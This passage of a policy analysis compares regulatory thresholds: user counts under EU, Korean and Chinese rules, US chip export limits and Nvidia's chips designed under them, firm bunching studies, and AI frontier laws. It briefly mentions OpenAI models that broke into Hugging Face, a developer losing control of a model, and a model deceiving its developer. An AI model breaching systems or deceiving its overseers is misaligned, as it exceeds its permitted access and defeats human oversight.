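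The online fashion retailer Zalando went to court over who counts as a user. It sells its own goods beside those of other merchants, and only the other merchants' offers make it a platform. Zalando argued that about 30 million people used that part of the site, based on those merchants' share of sales. The Commission counted all of the site's visitors, more than 83 million. The General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen only its own goods. The cutoff of 45 million fell between the two counts, so the definition of a user determined whether Zalando was above it.

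Providers count their own users. The Commission publishes their figures but notes that it has not necessarily accepted their methods, and it can ask providers how they calculated the numbers. A company just above the cutoff has a reason to prefer a method that counts fewer users. An error of 4% would have been enough to put Roblox on the other side of the cutoff, while even a 50% error would not have done so for ChatGPT.

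The unit also matters when comparing countries. A daily average counts frequent users more heavily than a monthly total does. South Korea's cutoff of one million daily users corresponds to three million monthly users if people open an app on ten days a month, and to 15 million if they open it on two. The number of registered users keeps growing even after people stop using the service. Under the Chinese rules, an app with a million registrations meets the test even if only 20,000 people still open it each month.

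South Korea also measures user numbers only once a year. A service that became popular in January 2026 would not meet the user test until 2027, based on its average for October to December. For a service growing as fast as ChatGPT search did in 2025, that wait would matter more than doubling the cutoff.

### Harms that grow with reach

A user count is a good proxy for expected harm when each additional user adds roughly the same amount. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful medical advice to one user in 100,000. It harms about 450 people if it has 45 million users and about one if it has 100,000, so duties that rise with the number of users roughly match the harm. Some harms depend on reach even more directly. A chatbot that rarely cites small newspapers can hurt them badly only if much of the public gets its news from it.

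Emotional dependence can ruin a person's life no matter how many other people use the service. Ten companion apps with five million users each could do as much harm as one with 50 million, but the EU's cutoff of 45 million would miss all ten. China's low figures, together with an assessment at launch, suit this kind of harm better than the EU's high figure, which suits harms to elections and public debate.

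Neither cutoff does much to protect against a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because one capable and malicious user is enough and the victims need not be users. Suppose that one user in 10,000 would attempt such an attack. The chance that a service has at least one such user is 63% with 10,000 users and 99% with about 46,000, so a law that applied only at the European cutoff of 45 million would apply far too late.

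A cutoff based on the number of users can miss dangerous models. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was still unreleased, so it had no public users, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot tell how many people run copies of it on their own computers. A compute threshold can still apply to such models because it does not depend on the number of users.

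## Export limits on AI chips and the chips built to meet them

The United States also sets numeric limits on hardware. Since October 2022, a company has needed a licence to sell China an AI chip above certain technical limits, and for most of that time officials' default was to refuse. Nvidia, which dominates the market for these chips, has more than once designed a chip to stay under the limits. These limits have probably affected what a company builds more visibly than any others in AI regulation.

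### The two tests of October 2022

The limits first appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. Its stated aim was to keep China from using advanced computing to modernise its armed forces, design weapons and monitor its citizens. A chip needed a licence only if it met both of these conditions:

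- a processing score of at least 4,800
- data transfer of at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips, not counting working memory

The processing score, which the bureau later named total processing performance (TPP), is a simple product:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Arithmetic with fewer bits is faster, so multiplying speed by the number of bits puts different formats on one scale. A chip reaches the 4,800 cutoff with 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or with 600 trillion at 8 bits. If a chip's scores differ between formats, the highest one counts. The speed is the theoretical maximum the manufacturer advertises, so nobody has to measure it. At 16 bits, Nvidia's A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is 4% above the cutoff.

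The bureau probably required both conditions to single out chips for large clusters. Training a big model means splitting the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so fast chips with slow links, such as gaming cards, are less useful for it. When the bureau dropped the link test a year later, it added an exemption for consumer chips, which supports this reading.

### Slower links on the same processor

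Nvidia could comply with the rule by keeping a chip below either threshold, and it chose to reduce the speed of the links between chips. It made the A800 and H800 for China. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, 2026) describes them as basically identical to the A100 and H100 apart from slower links. The H800 also has lower 64-bit performance, which matters for scientific simulation rather than for AI.

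| Chip | TPP | Links to other Nvidia chips (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | Not yet on sale | Licence, easier to get since January 2026 |

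A performance cutoff of 5,000 instead of 4,800 would have let Nvidia keep selling the A100. Small changes in the cutoffs would have made no difference for the two replacement chips, the A800 and H800. The H800 had more than three times the permitted performance, and a link cutoff of 550 would still have exempted both chips. It mattered far more that the rule required a licence only for chips that met both cutoffs. If meeting either one had been enough, the A800 and H800 would have needed a licence from the start.

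### The rewrite of October 2023

A year later the bureau removed the link test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to restrict a chip. The bureau said in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it had learned some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

The bureau also expected Chinese buyers to get around the limit by ordering more of a smaller chip. It therefore added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Suppose Nvidia had cut the H100's design into quarters. Each quarter would have a TPP of about 3,960, under the 4,800 threshold, and four of them would match one H100. But the density would still be about 19, and the new rule restricted any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

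A middle tier below these limits covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers of these chips had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*.

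Nvidia then designed three more chips mainly for export. Their published specifications put each of them just under a different edge of the middle tier:

| Chip | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Density | Nearest cutoff | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | Density of 3.2 | 1.8% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |

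The H20 has the same area of silicon as the H100 but only 15% of its processing performance. It needs the large area because a chip with a TPP of 2,368 must cover at least 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2. A chip of the same size with a TPP of 4,700 would have had a density of 5.8, which would have put it in the middle tier and required only a notification. Nvidia evidently preferred half the speed to the risk of a refusal. The bureau had meant to use the tier to review chips near the limit, but Nvidia treated the tier's lower edge as the limit for its main product.

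Once the link test was removed, the H20 could again have the H100's full link speed. It also reads data from memory faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes a second compared with about 3,350 for the H100, because no cutoff yet applied to memory speed.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted sales of the H20 without changing any published figure. Nvidia disclosed that officials had told it to get a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. In effect, the government restricted the H20 by name, although the chip fell below the cutoff. The administration reversed course three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

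The H200 is much stronger than the H20, with the H100's processor and better memory. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers abroad in return for a 25% fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect for China on 15 January. The bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, said export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

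The 2023 cutoffs still decide which chips need a licence. The AI Diffusion rule, which introduced the 10^26 cutoff for model exports, had kept them, and they outlasted it. The January 2026 rule changed only how officials treat the applications:

- Officials decide case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
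- For all other chips that need a licence, they still presume that they will refuse. Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of 56,000, is far outside the limits.

This time the government set the limit to fit existing chips. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names alongside Nvidia's H200, has a TPP of 20,800, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the vendor Introl. A limit of 16,000 would have allowed the H200 but excluded the MI325X, so the exact figure probably determined whether AMD could compete for these sales.

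The 2026 rule also makes it hard to design a new chip to fit just under the limit. A chip launched after January doesn't qualify, even with a TPP of 20,999. The seller must explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Shipments to China may not exceed half of the same product's shipments to American customers, so a product made only for China could not be shipped there at all.

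So far the limit of 21,000 has had little effect on how many chips reach China. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The American approvals were already in place by then, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

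The first deliveries under China's own import licences followed in August. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences are thought to allow each buyer up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland. Case-by-case review also gives more influence to the officials who run it. Kessler pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

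### What Chinese developers could do with the permitted chips

The best evidence on the first generation of export chips comes from DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the company's engineers, reports a training speed of 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, the model's 14.8 trillion tokens took about 54 days. The chips achieved between 39% and 44% of their peak speed, depending on how operations are counted. Clark had assumed 40% for ordinary H100s, so the H800's slower links seem to have slowed DeepSeek's training only a little.

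The slow links between chips did create extra engineering work for DeepSeek. Zhao and colleagues avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each calculation among several chips, because it was inefficient over those links. V3 consists of many sub-networks called experts and uses only a few for each token. The engineers let each token use experts on at most four nodes, which are groups of eight chips, to limit traffic between nodes. Up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip (15%) handled communication instead of training, though an H100 cluster would have needed some for this too.

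The number of chips may have constrained DeepSeek more than their speed did. DeepSeek's network design could connect 16,384 chips, but the company installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". V3 used 3.3 × 10^24 operations over 54 days. Eight times as many chips running for the same time could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25, which is above the European Union's compute threshold. The export limits may therefore have helped keep DeepSeek below that threshold.

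After October 2023, the restrictions on performance held developers back much more. By TPP, an H20 is 6.7 times slower than an H800, so training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about a year if they had run at the same share of their peak speed as the H800s did. A developer could instead buy 6.7 times as many chips, but each one needs power, space and network equipment. Del Sozzo calculates that the best American chip, the B300, had 23.6 times the H20's performance and 5.2 times its performance per dollar. The first figure overstates the gap for training because it uses the B300's speed at 4 bits, and developers usually train at 8 or 16. At 8 bits, the B300 is about 15 times faster.

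These figures are good evidence that the limits had an effect despite Nvidia's redesigns. The 2023 limits made large training runs several times slower or more expensive, though the 2022 limits had done little to slow an able team that had the chips. The 2023 limits did much less to stop companies from running finished models. When a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating, and the H20 fetches data faster than the H100. Reasoning models made this gap more important because they write at length before they answer.

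The H200 removes most of the disadvantage in training. Its approval cut the performance gap with the B300 from 23.6 to 3.5, the same gap as under the 2022 rule. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a think-tank analysis, argues that even half of American sales would dramatically improve China's capabilities. Beijing would have to let the chips in, though, and it now has domestic suppliers to protect. Del Sozzo points out that the restrictions gave China a strong incentive to develop alternatives.

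### Why the chips follow the number so closely

In 2023, the cutoff largely determined how fast a chip China could buy. If the cutoff had been 2,000 instead of 2,400, Nvidia would presumably have sold a chip with a TPP just under 2,000. Compute thresholds for models have had no such visible effect, and the conditions that made it possible for chips only partly apply to training compute.

Nvidia chooses its chips' specifications, so it could reduce them for one country while selling the full version elsewhere. A model developer also chooses its training compute in advance, but a model trained with less compute is weaker for every customer unless the developer pays for a second training run.

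The chip limits are also public and precise. Nvidia could design a chip that scored 1.3% below the cutoff because the score is calculated from its own published specifications. The compute thresholds are equally public, but a model's total compute is much harder to determine, and the European Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A developer that wanted to be sure of staying below a threshold would have to leave a wide margin, and one willing to cheat could change its estimate more easily than its model.

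The biggest difference is that a developer whose model exceeds a compute threshold can still sell it and only has to pay for compliance, while Nvidia could expect to earn nothing in China from a chip over the export limit. Its sales there came to about $17 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025.

Nvidia could also lower a chip's score while keeping much of its value, by cutting only what the rule measured. Model developers can similarly use distillation and other efficient methods to keep much of a model's capability while using less compute. But they have good reason to use these methods anyway, because they save money, so a strong model just under a compute threshold is much weaker evidence of avoidance than a chip with a TPP of 2,368.

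## What firms do near size thresholds outside AI

Nvidia is a single company, but economists have looked for behaviour like its chip redesigns among thousands of firms near cutoffs in labour, securities and merger law. They often use a bunching test, which compares the number of firms just below a cutoff with the number expected without the rule.

### How to measure bunching

A bunching test assumes that, without the rule, the number of firms at each size would follow a smooth curve. A country may have slightly fewer firms with 100 employees than with 99, but there is no natural reason for it to have half as many. Researchers fit a curve to the counts well away from the cutoff, extend it across the sizes near the cutoff and compare it with the actual counts there.

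Suppose a law imposes new duties on firms with 100 or more employees, and the counts look like this:

| Employees | Firms predicted by the curve | Actual firms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90–94 | 110 | 110 | 0 |
| 95–99 | 105 | 185 | +80 |
| 100–104 | 100 | 20 | −80 |
| 105–109 | 95 | 95 | 0 |

About 80 firms that would have had 100 to 104 employees have stayed below 100. The largest would have had 104, so it gave up five jobs to stop at 99. If each job brings in $6,000 of profit a year, that cost it $30,000 a year. No firm heading for 105 employees stayed below 100, which would have cost it $36,000 a year. The duties that start at 100 employees therefore cost a firm of this size between $30,000 and $36,000 a year.

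The counts show only how far firms moved, so the $6,000 figure has to come from another source. If the firms had kept all their workers and falsely reported having 99, at a risk worth $200 per hidden worker, the same table would imply that the duties cost only $1,000 to $1,200. Estimating that cost from bunching therefore requires knowing how the firms got below the threshold.

### French firms with 49 employees

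This problem is central to a dispute about France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. In the years economists have studied, a firm of that size had to set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), form a health and safety committee and share profits with its employees. These duties cost a typical firm tens of thousands of euros, according to *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022).

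Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007, focusing on about 200,000 manufacturers. In most countries, the number of firms falls with size along a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The French data show more firms just below 50 employees than this pattern predicts, and fewer just above. From about 59 employees, the number of firms follows a straight line again, but at a lower level.

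Garicano and colleagues thought the surplus of firms with 49 workers had chosen not to grow. They attributed the lower number of firms at larger sizes to firms hiring fewer people because the rules made each worker more expensive. In their model, the duties cost as much as a 2.3% tax on wages and reduce French GDP by 3.4%, or by 1.3% if wages can fall freely. The GDP figures depend heavily on the model. An earlier draft of the paper put the loss below 1% with flexible wages and above 5% with rigid ones.

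Employers report their own firm's size in these tax records. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, therefore recounted the workers from payroll declarations, where mistakes can lead to heavy fines. They used the same definition of size as the tax form, and the spike at 49 employees disappeared.

The share of firms that under-reported their workforce rose from about 50% to 70% at the 50-worker threshold. Firms with 50 workers tended to leave out one, firms with 51 left out two, and so on, a pattern that clerical errors would not follow. Under-reporting on the tax form carried little risk, because the figure did not affect the firm's taxes and labour inspectors used other definitions of size. But the declared figure was often the only one that a trade union could look up. About 25% of firms that declared just under 50 employees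 had a works council, compared with 60% of those that declared just over, and a firm's true size made almost no difference to whether it had one.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and doubted that it mattered much. They noted that France had 2,190 inspectors and that a break also appeared in payroll data, though less clearly. They also found that firms just below the line had unusually high productivity and investment per worker, as if they had too few workers. But a firm with 52 workers that declares 49 will look about 6% more productive per worker than it is, so under-reporting could also explain some of this pattern.

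The recount is the better evidence about the spike because it measures the same quantity from a source that employers cannot easily alter. Firms that under-reported also kept growing about as fast as firms that did not. The threshold seems to have changed the headcount many firms declared more than the number of people they employed, and the loss to the economy is probably well below 3.4% of GDP.

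### Listed companies that borrow to look smaller

American securities law measures a listed company by its public float, the market value of the shares held by outside investors. In *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022) collected this figure from the annual reports of US listed companies for 1994 to 2018 and studied three limits. The last column of the table gives the float that the largest company avoiding each limit would have had without the rule.

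| Limit | Years with the rule | What companies below it could avoid | Largest company that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 1994–2007 | Fuller disclosure | $27 million |
| $75 million | 2003–2007 | An outside audit of internal controls, and earlier filing deadlines | $95 million |
| $700 million | 2012–2018 | That audit and several reporting duties, for newly listed companies | $838 million |

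Ewens and colleagues compared each distribution with the one from years when the limit did not apply, rather than with a fitted curve. They found bunching only when the limit applied. Companies up to 8%, 26% and 20% above the three limits, respectively, reduced their float to get below them.

Most of these companies reduced their float by paying cash out to shareholders and borrowing to replace it. They also released more bad news in the second quarter of the financial year, but not in the third. The law measures the float at the end of the second quarter. Unlike the French firms, these companies actually reduced the measured quantity, but their investment and total assets did not change.

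To convert this into money, Ewens and colleagues used an outside estimate of what too much debt costs a company. The published version, *Regulatory costs of being public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024), puts the cost of each set of rules at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the limits. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* casts more doubt on such conversions, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to manage its float. It found only modest bunching at $75 million between 2003 and 2009 and almost none from 2010 to 2015, which weakens claims that the rules were a heavy burden.

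### Mergers that no longer needed notice

A cutoff can also change what firms do without producing bunching. American companies planning a merger above a certain size must notify the competition authorities and wait 10 to 30 days before completing it. In 2001 Congress raised the threshold from about $10 million to $50 million. The legal test for blocking a merger stayed the same, and the authorities could still challenge a merger of any size.

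In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied more than 57,000 mergers from 1994 to 2011, comparing those that the change had exempted from notice with larger ones that still required it. Within each group, Wollmann separated mergers between competitors from all others, since competitors have the most to fear from an investigation. Investigations of the newly exempt mergers fell almost to zero. Mergers between competitors rose sharply in that group but not among the larger ones.

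The increase was about 324 mergers between competitors a year, according to Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018). A bunching test could not have detected it, because negotiators like round numbers. There were 293 deals at exactly $50 million and between five and ten in each of the nearest $100,000 bands. The law also forbids companies to adjust the price of a deal to avoid notification. Companies responded mainly by attempting mergers they would not have risked before.

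They also became more secretive. Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* examined the roughly 60% of deals whose value the companies did not publish. By the end of the period, these deals had increased by nearly 50% relative to deals with a published value. Publicizing a merger that need not be reported is risky because it may alert officials who would otherwise never hear of the deal.

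This evidence doesn't prove that the higher limit was a mistake. Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objects that the industry categories are too broad to identify real competitors, and that some of the extra mergers may have been useful ones that the old paperwork had discouraged. Wollmann concedes that the 2019 study cannot weigh the harm against the savings. Later research on American kidney dialysis clinics partly makes that comparison for one industry. According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought benefits of roughly $2 billion at a cost of $10 million.

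### What makes firms respond

How strongly firms respond to a threshold depends heavily on how much their duties increase there. Before 2012, a listed company with a float below $700 million got 15 extra days to file its reports and little else, and Ewens and colleagues found no bunching there. Once Congress attached larger exemptions to the same number, companies began to bunch below it. In France, some lighter duties start at 10 employees, such as paying social security contributions monthly instead of quarterly, and Garicano and colleagues estimated their cost at close to zero.

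Firms also choose the easiest way to get below the line. French firms wrote a smaller number on a form, and American listed companies replaced shares with debt. The merger law made small adjustments to the price of a deal illegal, which may be one reason firms responded differently there. A regulator that measures something firms can change without changing their business should expect them to change it, and a large cluster below the line may then mean only that the rule is easy to avoid.

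A threshold's effect should also depend on how long firms must exceed it and how long it stays the same. Until 2019, the main French labour duties applied once a firm had been above 50 employees for 12 months within three years. Since then, some of the duties have applied only after five consecutive years, so a firm has less reason to hide a temporary rise. A fixed number gives firms time to learn how to stay below it. The American merger limit goes up every year, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021) describes, so a growing company may not have to hold back for long. There is less evidence on this point, though, because none of the three main studies compared a fixed limit with a moving one. Bunching at $75 million faded after 2009 even though the number had not changed.

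### Looking for bunching in training compute

No published study appears to have tested training-compute data for bunching. A convincing test would be difficult because there are too few models to compare, only about 30 above 10^25 operations in April 2025 according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. Suppose a smooth curve predicted three models between 9 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations. Chance alone would produce six or more about 8% of the time, so researchers would need to find at least seven, more than double the prediction, to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard. If the curve predicted 300 models, about 330 would be enough.

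Errors in the data would weaken the test further. Garicano and colleagues simulated how inaccurate size records would affect the pattern they found in France. With typical errors of around 50%, the effect of the rule almost vanished from the graph. Vladimir Nesov's two estimates for Anthropic's Opus 4 models differ by a factor of four. Comparing models from before and after a law, as Ewens and colleagues did with companies, is not much easier. The largest training runs grow so quickly that the earlier years are a poor guide to what developers would have built later without the law.

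The lack of a bunching result is therefore weak evidence that developers ignore the cutoffs. There are only a few dozen developers, so a regulator would learn more by asking for their training plans. If a company had planned a run of 1.3 × 10^25 operations and cut it to 9.8 × 10^24 after consulting its lawyers, that would be stronger evidence of the cutoff's effect than any histogram of training runs.

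The studies of other industries still suggest where to look for similar behaviour among AI developers. Training compute is hard to reduce without making the model worse, much as a French firm can't easily reduce the number of people it really employs. But developers also report the figure themselves, with some leeway in how to count it, as French firms do with the number on their tax forms. A developer at 1.2 × 10^25 operations would probably look for a favourable way of counting before it shrank its model. For a developer at 5 × 10^25, no honest counting method is likely to bring the total below the threshold, unless the rules exclude most of that compute.

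AI developers also have an option similar to listed companies' option of replacing shares with debt. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance (2025)* points out that a model can do better on a task by using more computation while answering, which does not count towards its training total. In one of its examples, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it gets 10,000 times as much computation in use. That is an extreme case, and the developer would have to pay for the extra computation every time somebody used the model. For a model slightly over a cutoff, a much smaller shift from training to use might be enough to get under it.

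Firms are less likely to bunch just below $500 million in revenue, the cutoff for California's full duties. A laboratory whose sales double every year would have to turn away hundreds of millions of dollars in business to stay below it, almost certainly far more than compliance would cost. It might delay some revenue by a few weeks, into the next calendar year, but that would postpone the duties by only one year.

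Wollmann's findings are the most relevant to the proposal to raise the European cutoff to 10^26. The European Commission could still designate a model below the new cutoff, just as the American authorities can still challenge a small merger. But the American authorities almost stopped investigating small mergers once companies no longer had to report them. The Commission would have an easier job because it would be watching tens of models, most of them publicized at launch, rather than thousands of deals that get little attention. It would still lose the early notice it now gets of models between the current and proposed cutoffs.

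## Whether developers can exploit differences between jurisdictions

Instead of shrinking its model to stay below a cutoff, a developer could try to arrange its business so that a higher cutoff applies. These were the main cutoffs in December 2026:

| Law | Quantity measured | Cutoff | Duties triggered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute | 10^25 operations | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
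| EU Digital Services Act | Monthly EU users | 45 million | Risk assessments, audits, data access for researchers | In force |
| California SB 53 | Training compute | 10^26 operations | Basic transparency and incident reports | In force |
| California SB 53, full duties | Compute and yearly revenue | 10^26 operations and $500 million | Also a public safety framework and reports on internal use | In force |
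| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | Similar, with faster incident reports and yearly outside audits | From January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Training compute | 10^26 operations | Safety duties | In force, with fines delayed |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Total revenue, AI revenue or daily users | 1 trillion won, 10 billion won or 1 million | A local representative for foreign firms | In force, with fines delayed |
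| California AI Transparency Act | Monthly visitors or users | 1 million | Hidden marks and a detection tool | In force |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Registered or monthly users | 1 million or 100,000 | Safety assessment | In force |
| US chip export rules | Processing score | 4,800, or less for dense chips | Export licence | In force |

The New York and Illinois rows follow a comparison by METR (2026). The EU's compute cutoff now differs tenfold from those of three American states and South Korea.

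### Three invented developers

Suppose that three companies each sell one chatbot in the EU, California, New York and Illinois, and that all the laws in the table have taken effect.

- Alder trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations and has $20 billion in yearly revenue.
- Birch trained its model with 3 × 10^26 operations and has $120 million in yearly revenue.
- Cedar trained its model with 4 × 10^24 operations, and 60 million people in the EU use its web search every month.

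| Developer | Duties today | If every compute cutoff were 10^25 | If every compute cutoff were 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | EU systemic-risk duties, nothing under the three state frontier laws | Full state duties as well | No systemic-risk duties in the EU |
| Birch | EU systemic-risk duties and basic state duties | No change | No change |
| Cedar | Basic EU duties for general-purpose models, and the Digital Services Act | No change | No change |

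Alder has 167 times Birch's revenue but no duties under SB 53, because its model is below 10^26 operations. It is the only one of the three that a common compute cutoff would affect. Changing the revenue cutoff would affect Birch, which would have the full duties if California went back to its earlier figure of $100 million.

Cedar's position depends on how officials classify its product. The Digital Services Act applies if the European Commission treats the chatbot as a search engine, as it did with ChatGPT. The Commission could also designate Cedar's model under the AI Act, whose criteria include the number of registered users. A compute cutoff of 10^26 would not change either decision.

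It is unclear how many real companies are in Alder's position. CSIS, using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, found only three models above 10^26 operations and concluded that SB 53 covered just their developers, xAI and OpenAI. The San Francisco Public Press had counted five covered companies. If CSIS is right, the other three (Anthropic, Google and Meta) are in Alder's position, with billions in revenue and models between the two thresholds. Anthropic, at least, has not tried to use that uncertainty to stay outside the law, and it published a compliance framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect.

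Alder could also stay below the American threshold on purpose. Suppose its next model would ideally take 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^25 would give up about a third of the compute, and Alder would still have to assess the model's risks for the EU. It would save only the extra cost of meeting the state laws, such as publishing reports and paying for the Illinois audit. A company with no European customers would save more, so it has a stronger reason to stay below the threshold.

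### What ties a developer to a law

The EU's AI Act applies to developers that put a model on the European market, wherever they are based. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". Deploying a model means making it available to someone else, for example to use or copy. One section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has similar wording. It bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a disclosure statement on file.

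SB 53 has no such clause, and Gluck notes that it is not expressly limited to developers based in California. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reads each of the three state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in that state. That would include every major developer in the world.

Moving offices or data centres therefore achieves little. Suppose Birch moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Dallas and trains its next model in Norway. It is still deploying the model in New York as long as people there can use it. To avoid New York's rules, Birch would have to stop serving those customers.

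Leaving the EU would usually cost a developer far more than complying. If Alder earned an eighth of its revenue there, leaving would cost it $2.5 billion a year in sales. Compliance at $50 million a year, a deliberately high guess, would cost only 2% of that. A small developer with few European customers might still decide to leave, since much of the cost of testing a model doesn't depend on how many people buy it.

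Location matters more for models that a company does not release. New York's law covers an unreleased model only if the company develops or operates it at least partly in the state. A laboratory with no staff or computers there could therefore keep such a model outside the law, however much compute it used. The European Act also applies mainly to models that reach the market. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so this is a serious gap, and lowering the compute cutoff would not close it.

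Whistleblower protection also depends on location. According to METR, SB 53 protects employees based in California. A company that moved its safety team to Texas would still have to publish its reports, but the team could lose that protection.

Developers of open-weight models can exclude Europe through a licence, although they can't easily stop people from copying the files. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out distribution in the EU and another firm builds the model into a product for the European market, that firm takes on the provider's duties. The original developer avoids those duties, but the other firm may then have to carry out an evaluation without the information it needs.

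A developer could also make a weaker product for one market, as Nvidia has done for China. It might sell Europeans a small model distilled from its best one. Because the Commission doesn't count the larger model's training, the small model could stay under 10^25 operations while keeping much of the larger one's ability. But European customers could then buy a better model from any rival that complied, and no developer is publicly known to have used this strategy to avoid the cutoff.

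### Which rule is the strictest

Most global developers will find it simpler to sell one model everywhere and meet the strictest rule. They can test the model for dangerous capabilities once and use the results in several reports. Crowell & Moring advise developers to run a single compliance programme for the three states and to plan incident response around the shortest deadline.

But no jurisdiction has the strictest rule on everything. Of the three states, only Illinois requires a yearly outside audit, which checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The EU asks for a more detailed report on each model than the states do, but the states require public reports, while in the EU the developer sends its report to the Commission's AI Office and publishes a summary only if needed to deal with the risk. Alder could therefore comply fully in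 Europe without telling the public in California anything about its model's risks.

The rules on incidents differ even more. The European deadlines below come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The table assumes that the model did not deceive its developer. Such deception can make an incident reportable in all three states.

| Incident | EU Code of Practice | California | New York and Illinois |
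|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's parameters, and nobody is hurt | 5 days | No report | No report |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, with no injuries and less than $1 billion in damage | 2 days | No report | No report |
| A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies | 10 days | 15 days | 72 hours |

If thieves copied Birch's model, the company would have five days to tell the AI Office. It would not have to tell any of the three states, even if the model had used a hundred times as much compute. After a death, however, the two states with the 72-hour limit are stricter than the EU. All three states set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent danger.

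The starting point of a deadline can matter as much as its length. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which could be well before it finishes investigating. Even specialists can get such details wrong. CSIS lists the usual deadline in Illinois as 15 days, although the act sets it at 72 hours.

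### Nine frameworks compared

CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments. Six were state bills, including the vetoed SB 1047 and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The other three were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the commitments that AI companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them.

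The frameworks agree much less on scope. The EU's list of risks includes large-scale manipulation of the public, which the American state bills leave out. The state bills define catastrophe by a high number of deaths or amount of damage, while the EU rules include violations of fundamental rights and harm to the environment. CSIS concludes that the EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any of the state bills.

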